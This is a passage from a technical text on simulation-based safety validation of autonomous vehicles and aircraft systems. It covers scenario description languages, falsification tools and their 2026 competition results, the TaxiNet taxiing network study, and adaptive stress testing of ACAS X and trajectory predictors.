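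Requirements can also cover the whole run. For example, `require eventually other.lane is ego.lane` would discard every run in which the other car never reaches the automated car's lane. A tester might add this line to remove uneventful runs, but then which runs count would depend on how the system under test drives. A cautious system that slows down early may never come close enough to trigger the cut-in, and discarding those runs would make its failure rate look higher than it was. A `require` statement limits which scenarios count, so testers have to state the car's safety requirement separately.

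### The same cut-in in OpenSCENARIO

An OpenSCENARIO XML file for this case would place the automated car at 100 km/h and the other car perhaps 40 metres ahead in the next lane at 80 km/h. The distance between the cars would trigger an event containing the lane change. The file can specify whether to measure that distance between the cars' nearest surfaces or their reference points, which avoids the square root above. The lane-change action can specify a duration of 3 seconds and the shape of the sideways movement. Declaring the speeds and distances as parameters would let a test program set other values.

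In the DSL, the central part would look roughly like this:

```
other.drive() with:
    speed(speed: [72kph..90kph])
    position([7m..15m], ahead_of: ego, at: start)
    lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
```

Another line would place the other car in the next lane at the start, and `cover` statements would record the speeds and gaps that occurred. The author specifies the gap at the start of the lane change, and the tool has to produce it. The driving software controls the automated car, so if that car slows down, the tool may have to adjust the other car's approach. Two tools could adjust it differently and both satisfy the file.

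### What a scenario file leaves to the simulator

All three languages leave part of the test to other software.

| | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Scenic program above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying a value | A test program sets a declared parameter | The tool picks a value within the constraints | Scenic draws from a stated distribution |
| Duration of the lane change | The author can state it in the action | The author can add a constraint | It results from the steering controller and the simulator |
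| Road | Usually a named file | A named file, or any map that meets the constraints | A named file |
| Effect of steering and braking | The simulator calculates it | The simulator calculates it | The simulator calculates it |

The second row matters for the cut-in because the duration of the lane change is one of the Japanese catalogue's five parameters. Scenic's library behaviour lets the user set the destination lane and the speed but not the duration, so a simulator with a heavier car or slower steering could make the lane change take longer and give the automated car more time to react.

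The reactions of other drivers are a larger gap. In the program above, the other driver never abandons the lane change, however close the automated car comes. OpenSCENARIO XML does not include models of driver behaviour, as ASAM's *Introduction* states, so they have to come from elsewhere. Scenic includes a driver model that brakes fully when another vehicle comes within 10 metres. At the default speed of 25 metres per second, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 39 metres to stop, so this model would often brake too late to avoid a stationary car. Scenic can instead use the autopilot built into CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but the same behaviour isn't available in other simulators.

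Even a fully specified movement can produce different results depending on the type of action used. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* distinguishes "exact" actions, for which a tool may ignore a vehicle's physical limits, from "target" actions, which respect those limits and get as close as possible to the requested values. The Japanese cut-in includes an acceleration of 9 m/s², which few cars could reach at motorway speed. An exact action could still produce that acceleration, but a target action would limit it to what the simulated car could achieve.

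Software tools also support the standards only in part. According to MathWorks, its Driving Scenario Designer doesn't support lanes of variable width and doesn't import road objects or traffic signals from OpenDRIVE, so a test of stopping at a red light would be missing the light. The open-source simulator openPASS treats pedestrians as simplified vehicles, according to the Eclipse Foundation, so a pedestrian who turns sharply may move differently there than in a simulator with a walking model.

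ASAM accepts that results will not necessarily be the same on different simulators. Fremont and colleagues ran identical Scenic code in CARLA and in another simulator, LGSVL, and showed scenes from both. This is good evidence that a program can move between simulators unchanged, but comparing scenes can't establish that a driving system would crash equally often in each. To check for differences between the simulators, a tester could run one simple controller through the same file in both and compare the speeds and gaps over time. If those differ, a difference in crashes may have nothing to do with the system under test. A test report should therefore name the simulator, its version, the map and the driver models along with the scenario file.

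### Scenario files written by language models

A language model can draft a scenario file from a written description, such as a police crash report, which could make crash databases much easier to use. But a report may record only that one car moved into another's path, without the gap or the speeds, so the model has to supply those numbers. A range in Scenic expresses this uncertainty better than a single invented value, although the limits of the range are still guesses.

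A program can check an XML file against the published schema, and Scenic rejects code it can't parse. If a requirement is impossible, the sampler reaches its limit without producing a scene. These checks don't catch a valid file that describes the wrong event.

For example, a model might translate "a gap of 11 metres" into a trigger distance of 11 in the Scenic program, instead of 16. The program would run normally, but the bumpers would be only 5.9 metres apart when the lane change began. With the cars travelling at 100 and 80 km/h, the time to collision would be about 1.1 seconds instead of 2. The careful driver in the Japanese framework, who needs 7.8 metres to match the other car's speed, could no longer avoid the crash.

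The share of generated files that run is only an upper limit on the share that are correct. To measure the correct share, someone has to compare the speeds, gaps and order of events in each run with the original crash report. If the report omits those values, the comparison can show that a scenario is consistent with the crash, but not that it reproduces it.

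## Falsification as a search for failures

A scenario file with ranges doesn't specify which values to simulate. In falsification, a program chooses them, searching for a disturbance sequence $\mathbf{x}$ that makes the system violate the safety requirement $\psi$. The tester must first define the set $X$ of sequences the program may use.

A verdict of "pass" or "fail" gives a falsification tool little information about where to search. A car that misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres passes, and so does a car that misses by 10 metres, although the first run is a much better starting point for finding a crash. Falsification tools therefore give each run a number that measures how close it came to failure.

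### Robustness values

Testers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as $d > 2$ for a distance $d$ in metres. Testers combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and add "always" ($\Box$) or "eventually" ($\Diamond$) with a time window. For example,

$$\Box_{[0,30]}\,(d > 2)$$

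means that the car stays more than 2 metres from the pedestrian for the first 30 seconds.

The robustness value $\rho$ measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the requirement. At each moment the margin is $d(t) - 2$, and an "always" requirement is only as safe as its worst moment, so

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,(d(t) - 2).$$

Suppose the required gap is 2 metres and the simulator records gaps of 8.0, 5.2, 3.1 and 4.6 metres. The margins are 6.0, 3.2, 1.1 and 2.6 metres, and the run scores 1.1, the smallest margin. A run with a smallest gap of 1.4 metres scores −0.6, which makes it a failure.

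Longer requirements combine the scores of their parts. "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, because both parts must hold. "Or" takes the maximum, "eventually" takes the maximum over time, and "not" reverses the sign. If the car must also stay more than 1 metre from the kerb and its smallest kerb distance is 1.4 metres, that part scores 0.4 and the combined score is $\min(1.1, 0.4) = 0.4$.

Comparing margins this way causes trouble when they have different units. One requirement comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, whose latest falsification results appear in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. If a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, its speed must stay below 35 mph for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the score is

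$$\rho = \max(\text{peak rpm} - 3000,\ 35 - \text{top speed}).$$

In two hypothetical runs, the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm, but one car reaches 20 mph and the other 38 mph. Both runs score 400, although the second car is already too fast and would violate the requirement at lower engine speeds. The search can't distinguish the runs because a difference of hundreds of rpm outweighs a difference of a few mph in the score. If engine speed were measured in thousands of rpm, the runs would score 15 and 0.4, and the search would correctly favor the second.

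Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the quantities as a remedy, but the tester may not know the ranges needed to do this. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids the comparison by selecting parts of the formula and trying to violate them one at a time.

### The search loop

With a score available, the search repeats four steps. The figures here are invented.

1. **Sample.** The program picks a disturbance from $X$, such as a pedestrian who steps out after 0.5 seconds.
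2. **Simulate.** The simulator runs the driving software against this pedestrian.
3. **Score.** The tool computes the robustness value, say 1.1.
4. **Propose.** If the score is negative, the tool returns the disturbance as a failure. Otherwise it picks another one, such as a delay of 0.8 seconds, and goes back to step 2 until it runs out of simulations.

Most disturbances take more than one number to describe. In the competition's car-following benchmark, the tool can set the lead car's throttle and brake every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, which gives 40 numbers. Shorter steps would make the search harder, but 5-second steps leave a one-second tap on the brake outside $X$, so no tool can find a failure that requires one.

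Search methods differ mainly in the fourth step. The table covers three common tools. S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes, and VerifAI is a toolkit for systems with learned components.

| Method | How it proposes the next disturbance | Main weakness | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws it without regard to earlier scores | Slow when failures are rare | S-TaLiRo, VerifAI |
| Simulated annealing | Changes the current one slightly, and sometimes accepts a worse score | Can need many simulations | S-TaLiRo, Breach |
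| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks a promising or uncertain point | Copes poorly with many dimensions or many samples | S-TaLiRo, VerifAI |
| Evolutionary methods | Combine and mutate the best of a population | No guarantee of reaching the worst case | S-TaLiRo, Breach |

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts worse scores to escape dead ends, where every small change makes the run safer but a crash exists elsewhere. It moves from score $c$ to a higher score $c'$ with probability $e^{-\beta(c'-c)}$. For a step from 1.1 to 1.6, that is 37% when $\beta = 2$ but only 0.7% when $\beta = 10$, so raising $\beta$ during the search shifts it from exploring widely to moving mostly towards lower scores. Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each simulation, which is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours.

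### Results of the 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification category, and the organisers named no winner. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per trial. The table compares six approaches on a model of a car's automatic transmission, in which the tool controls the throttle and brake. Each cell gives the number of successful trials and the average number of simulations in those trials.

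| Approach | Speed stays below 120 mph for 20 s | First gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 s | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 65 mph for 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 10 (20.5) | 10 (326.8) |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 | 10 (85.9) | 10 (228.5) |
| Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo) | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (10.1) | 9 (472.1) |
| Evolutionary search (ForeSee) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (149.4) |
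| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (34.6) |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 (1) | 10 (36.4) | 8 (239.1) |

Random search did better than most of the other methods on the gear requirement, where failures are common. Even the Bayesian method's result of 10.1 simulations did not depend on its statistical model, because the method samples 100 points before it uses the model to guide the search. Random search found no failures on the 120 mph requirement.

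GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, and its first input broke the 120 mph limit in every trial. The prompts include the signal names "throttle" and "brake", which make full throttle without braking an obvious input to try. Signal names help when common sense is enough to guess the cause of a failure, but they did not help with the gear requirement.

The comparison is rough because ATheNA's developers studied the model and added a hand-written score for each requirement, while the Bayesian method had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.

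The competition's flight benchmark models the automatic ground collision avoidance system of an F-16 fighter, which is a conventional controller. The tool chooses only the aircraft's attitude at the start, with the nose pointing 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Four approaches found a crash in all ten trials, after an average of 46 to 389 simulations depending on the approach. The organisers could not confirm the crashes because their checking program doesn't support this model. It is also unclear whether any controller could have recovered from such a steep dive.

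Most of the benchmarks contain no learned controller. One exception is a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, and none of the tools tested on it found a failure.

### A neural network for taxiing

A study of a larger learned system searched for the causes of failures as well as the failures themselves. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering. Boeing gave the network to the testers at Berkeley without describing its training images, so they didn't know where its weak spots might be.

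They connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane and wrote a Scenic program that varied six things:

- the aircraft's starting position across the runway, up to 8 metres either side of the centreline
- its starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its starting angle, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain

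Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started further away than that, the testers allowed 10 seconds to get there, after which the aircraft had to stay within the limit until the 30-second run ended. With $e(t)$ as the distance from the centreline, the robustness value is

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le s \le 10}\ \min_{s \le t \le 30}\ (1.5 - e(t)).$$

An aircraft that comes within 0.5 metres after 8 seconds and never strays further than that again scores at least 1.0.

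Random sampling was enough to find failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. The Scenic program made a start 8 metres off the centreline as likely as a start on it, so these percentages are not failure rates for a real airport.

Plotting the scores against each condition showed when and where TaxiNet failed. It did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the runway was bright and easy to see.

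The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the failures they had found, using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering controller.

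Next they trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, drawn from their own Scenic scenarios.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Draws spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

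Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. At the crossing, the last version rarely left the runway but still strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the two versions before it. Adding images of known failures to an existing training set worked less well than adding ordinary images. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. The gains were measured on X-Plane images from much the same program as the training images, and real runways may differ from both.

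The testers later ran a guided search on the first retrained network, using VerifAI's cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the worst runs. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 95% of its samples between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway. That stretch contains the crossing, so the search had found the weak spot without anyone consulting the airport map.

### Diffusion-guided search

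Some newer tools learn what a run looks like before they start searching. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Here each sample is a pair, consisting of an input $x$ and the trajectory $y$ that follows from it. The method has two phases:

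1. Before the search, the diffusion model learns from 500 or 4,000 random pairs. This gives a distribution $p_\theta(x, y)$, which stays the same for every requirement.
2. During the search, a second network learns a score $S(x, y)$ that is higher for runs closer to failure. The score steers the diffusion model as it produces candidates, and the simulator runs one of them. If it doesn't fail, its result improves the score for the next round.

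The steering aims at the distribution

$$p_\beta(x, y) \propto p_\theta(x, y)\, e^{\beta S(x, y)}.$$

With $\beta = 20$, a score 0.1 higher makes a candidate $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to the others. This raises the share of failures only if failing runs tend to score higher than safe ones.

DIFFTILT's results varied with the problem. On a requirement that five cars in a row keep their distance, the version trained on 4,000 pairs found failures in all ten trials, using 10 to 18 simulations on average. FReaK, a strong existing tool, needed 110.5. DIFFTILT's count excludes its 4,000 training runs, and at a saving of about 100 simulations per search, it would take about 40 such searches to make up for them. On the automatic transmission, FReaK found every failure within nine simulations on average, while DIFFTILT never found a violation of the 120 mph limit or of two of the four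 gear requirements. Because a gear is either engaged or not, many different inputs get the same score, and the search has no gradient to follow.

DIFFTILT did best with a lorry and trailer, succeeding in all ten trials of six scenarios, whereas FReaK succeeded only once in two of them. But the requirement being tested was that the vehicle never reaches its goal, so each "failure" was a run in which the vehicle did reach it. The experiment therefore measures how well the method finds rare events, none of which was a crash. DIFFTILT also guided its search with a more detailed score that FReaK's method could not use.

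### Implausible failures

A search that only tries to lower a score will use whatever the simulator permits. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that programs trained to generate dangerous scenarios can exploit loopholes in the simulator, or keep producing a few kinds of crash that are easy to cause. The behavior of other road users is one likely loophole, because popular traffic simulators move them by simple rules or replay recorded paths (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). A replayed car doesn't react, so if the automated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car may hit it from behind.

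One defence is to restrict $X$ to conditions that could occur. TaxiNet's failures are convincing because clear afternoons and runway crossings are ordinary, unlike images with individual pixels altered to fool the network. Testers can also add a penalty for breaking traffic law, or for disturbances that a disturbance model rates as improbable, as adaptive stress testing does. DIFFTILT keeps its candidates close to its training data, but this favours realistic inputs only if the training data are realistic, and in these experiments they were random. Stronger steering can also push candidates away from that data.

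SPHINX examines the driving policy as well as the outcome, because two collisions can have the same score even if the car detected a hazard too late in one and steered erratically in the other. It looks at which parts of the image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy's decisions were and how abruptly its controls changed. A vision-language model turns this evidence into a diagnosis, and a language model writes new scenarios that target the suspected weakness. Do and colleagues report that retraining on these scenarios made several driving systems more robust than retraining on scenarios from earlier generators. The diagnosis could still be wrong, so testers would need to confirm it with an experiment like the one on TaxiNet's shadows.

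### From a search result to a safety claim

The claim under test is universal: for every $\mathbf{x}$ in $X$, the simulated system satisfies $\psi$. One failure $\mathbf{x}^*$ refutes it if three premises hold:

1. $\mathbf{x}^*$ belongs to $X$.
2. The simulator, given $\mathbf{x}^*$, produces the reported run.
3. That run violates $\psi$.

Anyone with the same simulator can check all three premises by replaying the run, and the competition shows why this is worth doing. In one benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO used values just under the limit but rounded them to exactly 61.2 in its results file, so the checking program rejected them as outside $X$. Another tool, FalCAuN, samples the run only at intervals, so it can report that something never happened when it happened between two samples, which breaks the third premise.

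If the premises hold, the universal claim is false, however many other runs succeed. Extending this conclusion to a real vehicle also requires that the disturbance can occur on the road or runway and that the vehicle would respond as the simulated one did.

A search that finds no failure proves much less. It establishes that the system is safe throughout $X$ only if it would have found a failure had there been one. Random search can only bound how common failures are. On the 120 mph requirement, it found no failures in 15,000 simulations, so by the $3/n$ rule, at 95% confidence, at most 0.02% of the allowed inputs fail when all inputs count equally. That bound is compatible with the failures that reinforcement learning found in about 31 simulations.

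Part-X, a search method in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to provide a guarantee for a guided search. It divides $X$ into regions, models the robustness value in each, and estimates upper and lower bounds on the share of $X$ that fails. On the F-16 benchmark it found no crash and estimated both bounds as zero, although four other approaches reported crashes. More worryingly, it also gave an upper bound of zero for a requirement on second gear, even though it had found violations of that requirement in all ten trials. Random search needed only 74 simulations on average to violate the same requirement, which suggests that roughly one input in 74 fails. Part-X assumes that the robustness value changes continuously within small regions, and the jumps caused by gear changes may explain this error.

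Even without a guarantee, a search that finds no failure can be some evidence of safety. ForeSee found the 120 mph failure in eight of ten trials. If it were equally likely to find any failure in a new controller, one search that found nothing would divide the odds that a failure exists by five. But a tool's success rate on known failures is a poor predictor of its chance of finding an unknown one. Simulated annealing, for example, succeeded in every trial on two of the requirements in the table and in none on the third.

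## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A search for any failure can return crashes that would almost never happen. Another driver can nearly always cause a collision by swerving into the car at the last moment, for example, and a long list of such crashes is of little use to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method in full and applies it to a collision avoidance system for airliners.

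### The problem and the reward

The disturbance model gives each disturbance $x_t$ a probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which can depend on the state of the simulation $s_t$ at that moment. The probability of a whole run is the product of these values. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which run comes first, so the task is

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

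Lee and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. The model has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The test program is the decision-maker, its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the world the program acts on. The search can then use reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

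The reward has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely} \end{cases}$$

The first part of the reward penalizes every unusual disturbance, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The second is a bonus for reaching a failure, often set to zero, which is the same for a light bump as for a fatal crash. The third is a penalty for how far the run stayed from failure, measured, for example, by the smallest distance between two aircraft. Like the robustness value in falsification, it separates a near miss from an uneventful run.

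### An example with two crashes

In an invented example, a run at a pedestrian crossing has five steps. At each step the pedestrian hesitates with probability 0.1, lurches towards the car with probability 0.0001, and otherwise walks normally. One type of crash requires a single lurch, and another requires three hesitations.

| Run | Sum of log-probabilities | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One lurch, four normal steps (crash) | 4 ln 0.8999 + ln 0.0001 = −9.63 | 0.000066 |
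| Three hesitations, two normal steps (crash) | 2 ln 0.8999 + 3 ln 0.1 = −7.12 | 0.00081 |
| Five normal steps (no crash) | 5 ln 0.8999 = −0.53 | 0.59 |

Adaptive stress testing selects the three hesitations because together they are about 12 times as likely as the lurch. If the crash took five hesitations, their combined probability would be only 0.00001, and the method would select the lurch.

The last row shows why the penalty has to be large. Suppose the car misses the pedestrian by 2 metres in that run. With a bonus of zero and a penalty of 2, the safe run scores −2.53, which is higher than both crashes, so the program would return it instead of a crash. Koren and colleagues avoided this in their pedestrian-crossing study with a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

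### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues received their collision avoidance system as compiled software whose internal state they could not see. Their program therefore chose random seeds, the numbers that initialize a random number generator, and the simulator used each seed to draw a disturbance from the model. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

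Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of these lists. Each run has three stages:

1. Starting from the root, the program follows the seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$. Here $Q$ is the average reward collected from that seed onwards, $N$ counts the visits to this point in the tree, and $n$ counts the times the program has tried the seed. The square root favours seeds it has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly.
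2. On reaching a point outside the tree, the program adds it and finishes the run with random seeds.
3. It uses the run's total reward to update $Q$ for every seed it followed within the tree.

A cap on the number of seeds at each point stops the program from trying a new seed every time. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, the program would try only about 320 different seeds for the first step in 2,000 runs, which leaves plenty of runs to follow up the promising ones.

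Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network can learn that a slightly faster pedestrian passes slightly closer to the car, whereas neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. It usually needs the simulation's state as input, although a recurrent network can partly make up for missing information by remembering earlier steps. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used such a network to steer several ships towards a vessel with collision avoidance software. They report that the trained network worked across different encounters and could be made effective against another version of the software. Developers would then not have to restart the search after every update.

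Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning at the pedestrian crossing. With the pedestrian starting two metres from the middle of the lane, they report 491 million simulator steps for tree search and 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. But they multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100, to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search took about six times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning, not 600 times. From four metres, a single tree search found a collision after about 18,500 steps, compared with 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning. However, the crashes that deep reinforcement learning found were more probable in every scenario, partly because tree search left small sensor errors throughout the run, which together made its crashes less probable.

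### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Collision avoidance systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, follows a large set of hand-written if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses dynamic programming to compute the best action for each situation from a probabilistic model (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Nobody wrote its individual decisions by hand, although it isn't trained on examples the way a driving network is.

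Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from the whole US airspace. Each search kept the starting positions fixed and varied how the pilots flew. The simulated pilots followed ACAS X's advice perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first advice and three seconds for later advice. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

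Tree search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, using 2,000 runs per encounter. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every disturbance at random from the model, found none in the same computing time on the same laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds.

The 18% is far above the rate at which ACAS X fails, because it is the share of encounters in which a search for failures found at least one failing run, and the starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict. In a separate simulation of about 6 million encounters from the same Lincoln Laboratory model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of 0.017%. For the 82 encounters in which the search found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed one or none was possible.

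Several failures depended on the pilots' delay. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb above the other aircraft, but the two crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other, so the climb brought them together. In other failures, one aircraft flew level until it was about to pass another and then suddenly accelerated vertically towards it. The model probably overstates how likely these failures are, because it omits the traffic alerts that warn pilots before any advice to manoeuvre.

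Searches with three aircraft found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the system told them to keep the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, so finding it again is good evidence that the method can uncover real design faults.

### Differential stress testing

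A new system can be safer overall and still fail where the old one would have coped. Differential stress testing searches for such cases by running two simulators with the same seeds, one for each system. For ACAS X and TCAS, the total reward is

$$G_{\text{ACAS X}} - G_{\text{TCAS}} + \sum_t \left(\log p_t^{\text{ACAS X}} + \log p_t^{\text{TCAS}}\right),$$

where $G$ is the bonus $R_E$ if that system fails and $-d$ if it doesn't. The program scores best when ACAS X fails, TCAS keeps the aircraft well apart, and both runs are likely.

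Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X, from ten encounters. When the researchers swapped the roles of ACAS X and TCAS, the search found 39 such runs under TCAS, from 22 encounters.

In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough. ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which avoids many unnecessary alerts, but here the delay left too little time. A designer can use a case like this to judge whether reducing alerts is worth the added risk.

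The counts are weaker evidence about overall safety. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, but up to ten of them could be variations on one encounter. Comparing 22 encounters against ten is fairer, though this still counts only what the search found. Large random simulations measure overall safety more directly, and ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision in them by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The stress tests contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which researchers also tried to verify by formal proof. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted the system in September 2018.

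### From a simple driving simulator to a detailed one

Even an efficient search needs thousands of simulator steps, which takes a lot of computing time if each step renders realistic camera images and runs the full driving software. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that first finds a crash in a simple simulator and then adapts it to a detailed one. The method starts the detailed simulation shortly before the crash and learns to cause a failure from there. It then moves the starting point back and repeats this until it can cause a failure from the beginning. If it moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the crash as an artifact of the simple simulator.

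In one test, the detailed simulator added a realistic model of how the car's laser sensor tracks a pedestrian. A direct search took 135,000 detailed steps to find a failure. The adapted search took 100,000 steps in a simpler simulator, then 6,330 detailed ones. In DriveSim, a commercial simulator from NVIDIA, the adapted search took 4,060 steps and ten hours. At that speed, a search of 135,000 steps would take almost two weeks.

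All these tests used the hand-written driving rule from the earlier crossing study. They show that the search needs little enough computation to be practical in a detailed simulator, but not how well it finds faults in a large driving network. The shortcut may also miss failures that exist only in the detailed simulator, because the program has no crash to start from.

### Flight plans that confuse a trajectory predictor

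The method also works on software that receives all its inputs at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested the part of a commercial flight management system, then under development, that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints and the expected winds. The stress-testing program chose the waypoints one after another, as if they were steps in time, for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A turn counted as a failure if its predicted length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

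| Source of the test cases | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random draws from the disturbance model | 5 | 128 |
| Random routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |

The developers had been checking the software against the database in the last row, so the search found a fault that their usual check was likely to miss. In one example, two waypoints were only 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles too far. But the last row shows no failures, so by the $3/n$ rule, at most 0.06% of the database's routes trigger the fault, at 95% confidence. Moss and colleagues add that engineers would have to simulate the full system to learn how such an error affects a flight.

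The reward in this study included both the size of the error and the probability of the inputs, so the highest-scoring failure may be an unusually severe one rather than the most likely one.

### Near-identical failures

The 4,394 failures reflect far fewer distinct problems. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and once the search had found a failure, it kept finding slight variations of it. Reinforcement learning encourages this because a slightly more probable version of a known crash reliably earns more reward.

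Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, searched for failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures they found, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then added a reward for paths that differed from earlier failures. The next 25 included four in which the car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian and six in which the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault.

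In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical account of safe driving, for more than a set share of the run. This rule defined blame, which the first crossing study had not done. In most of the crashes the experiment found, the car broke the rules in more than a quarter of the time steps. But the reaction times and braking limits in the rules affect which crashes count, so a developer could hide failures by choosing lenient values.

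A more thorough remedy is to sample from all failing runs in proportion to their probability. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) does this with several sampling chains, so that different chains can settle on different kinds of failure. The method requires calculating how small changes in the disturbances alter the run, so it can't be used on a system supplied only as compiled software.

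*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) instead trains a diffusion model to generate failures at an intersection. The model covered the range of failures better than the cross-entropy method, which in one scenario produced too many of a rare kind and too few of others. However, more of the diffusion model's samples were safe. A diffusion model can still miss some kinds of failure when a common one dominates its training data. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), most of the data came from crashes with cars from the north, and the model failed to generate crashes with cars from other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved this, but testers can split the data that way only if they know the categories in advance.

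### Errors in the disturbance model

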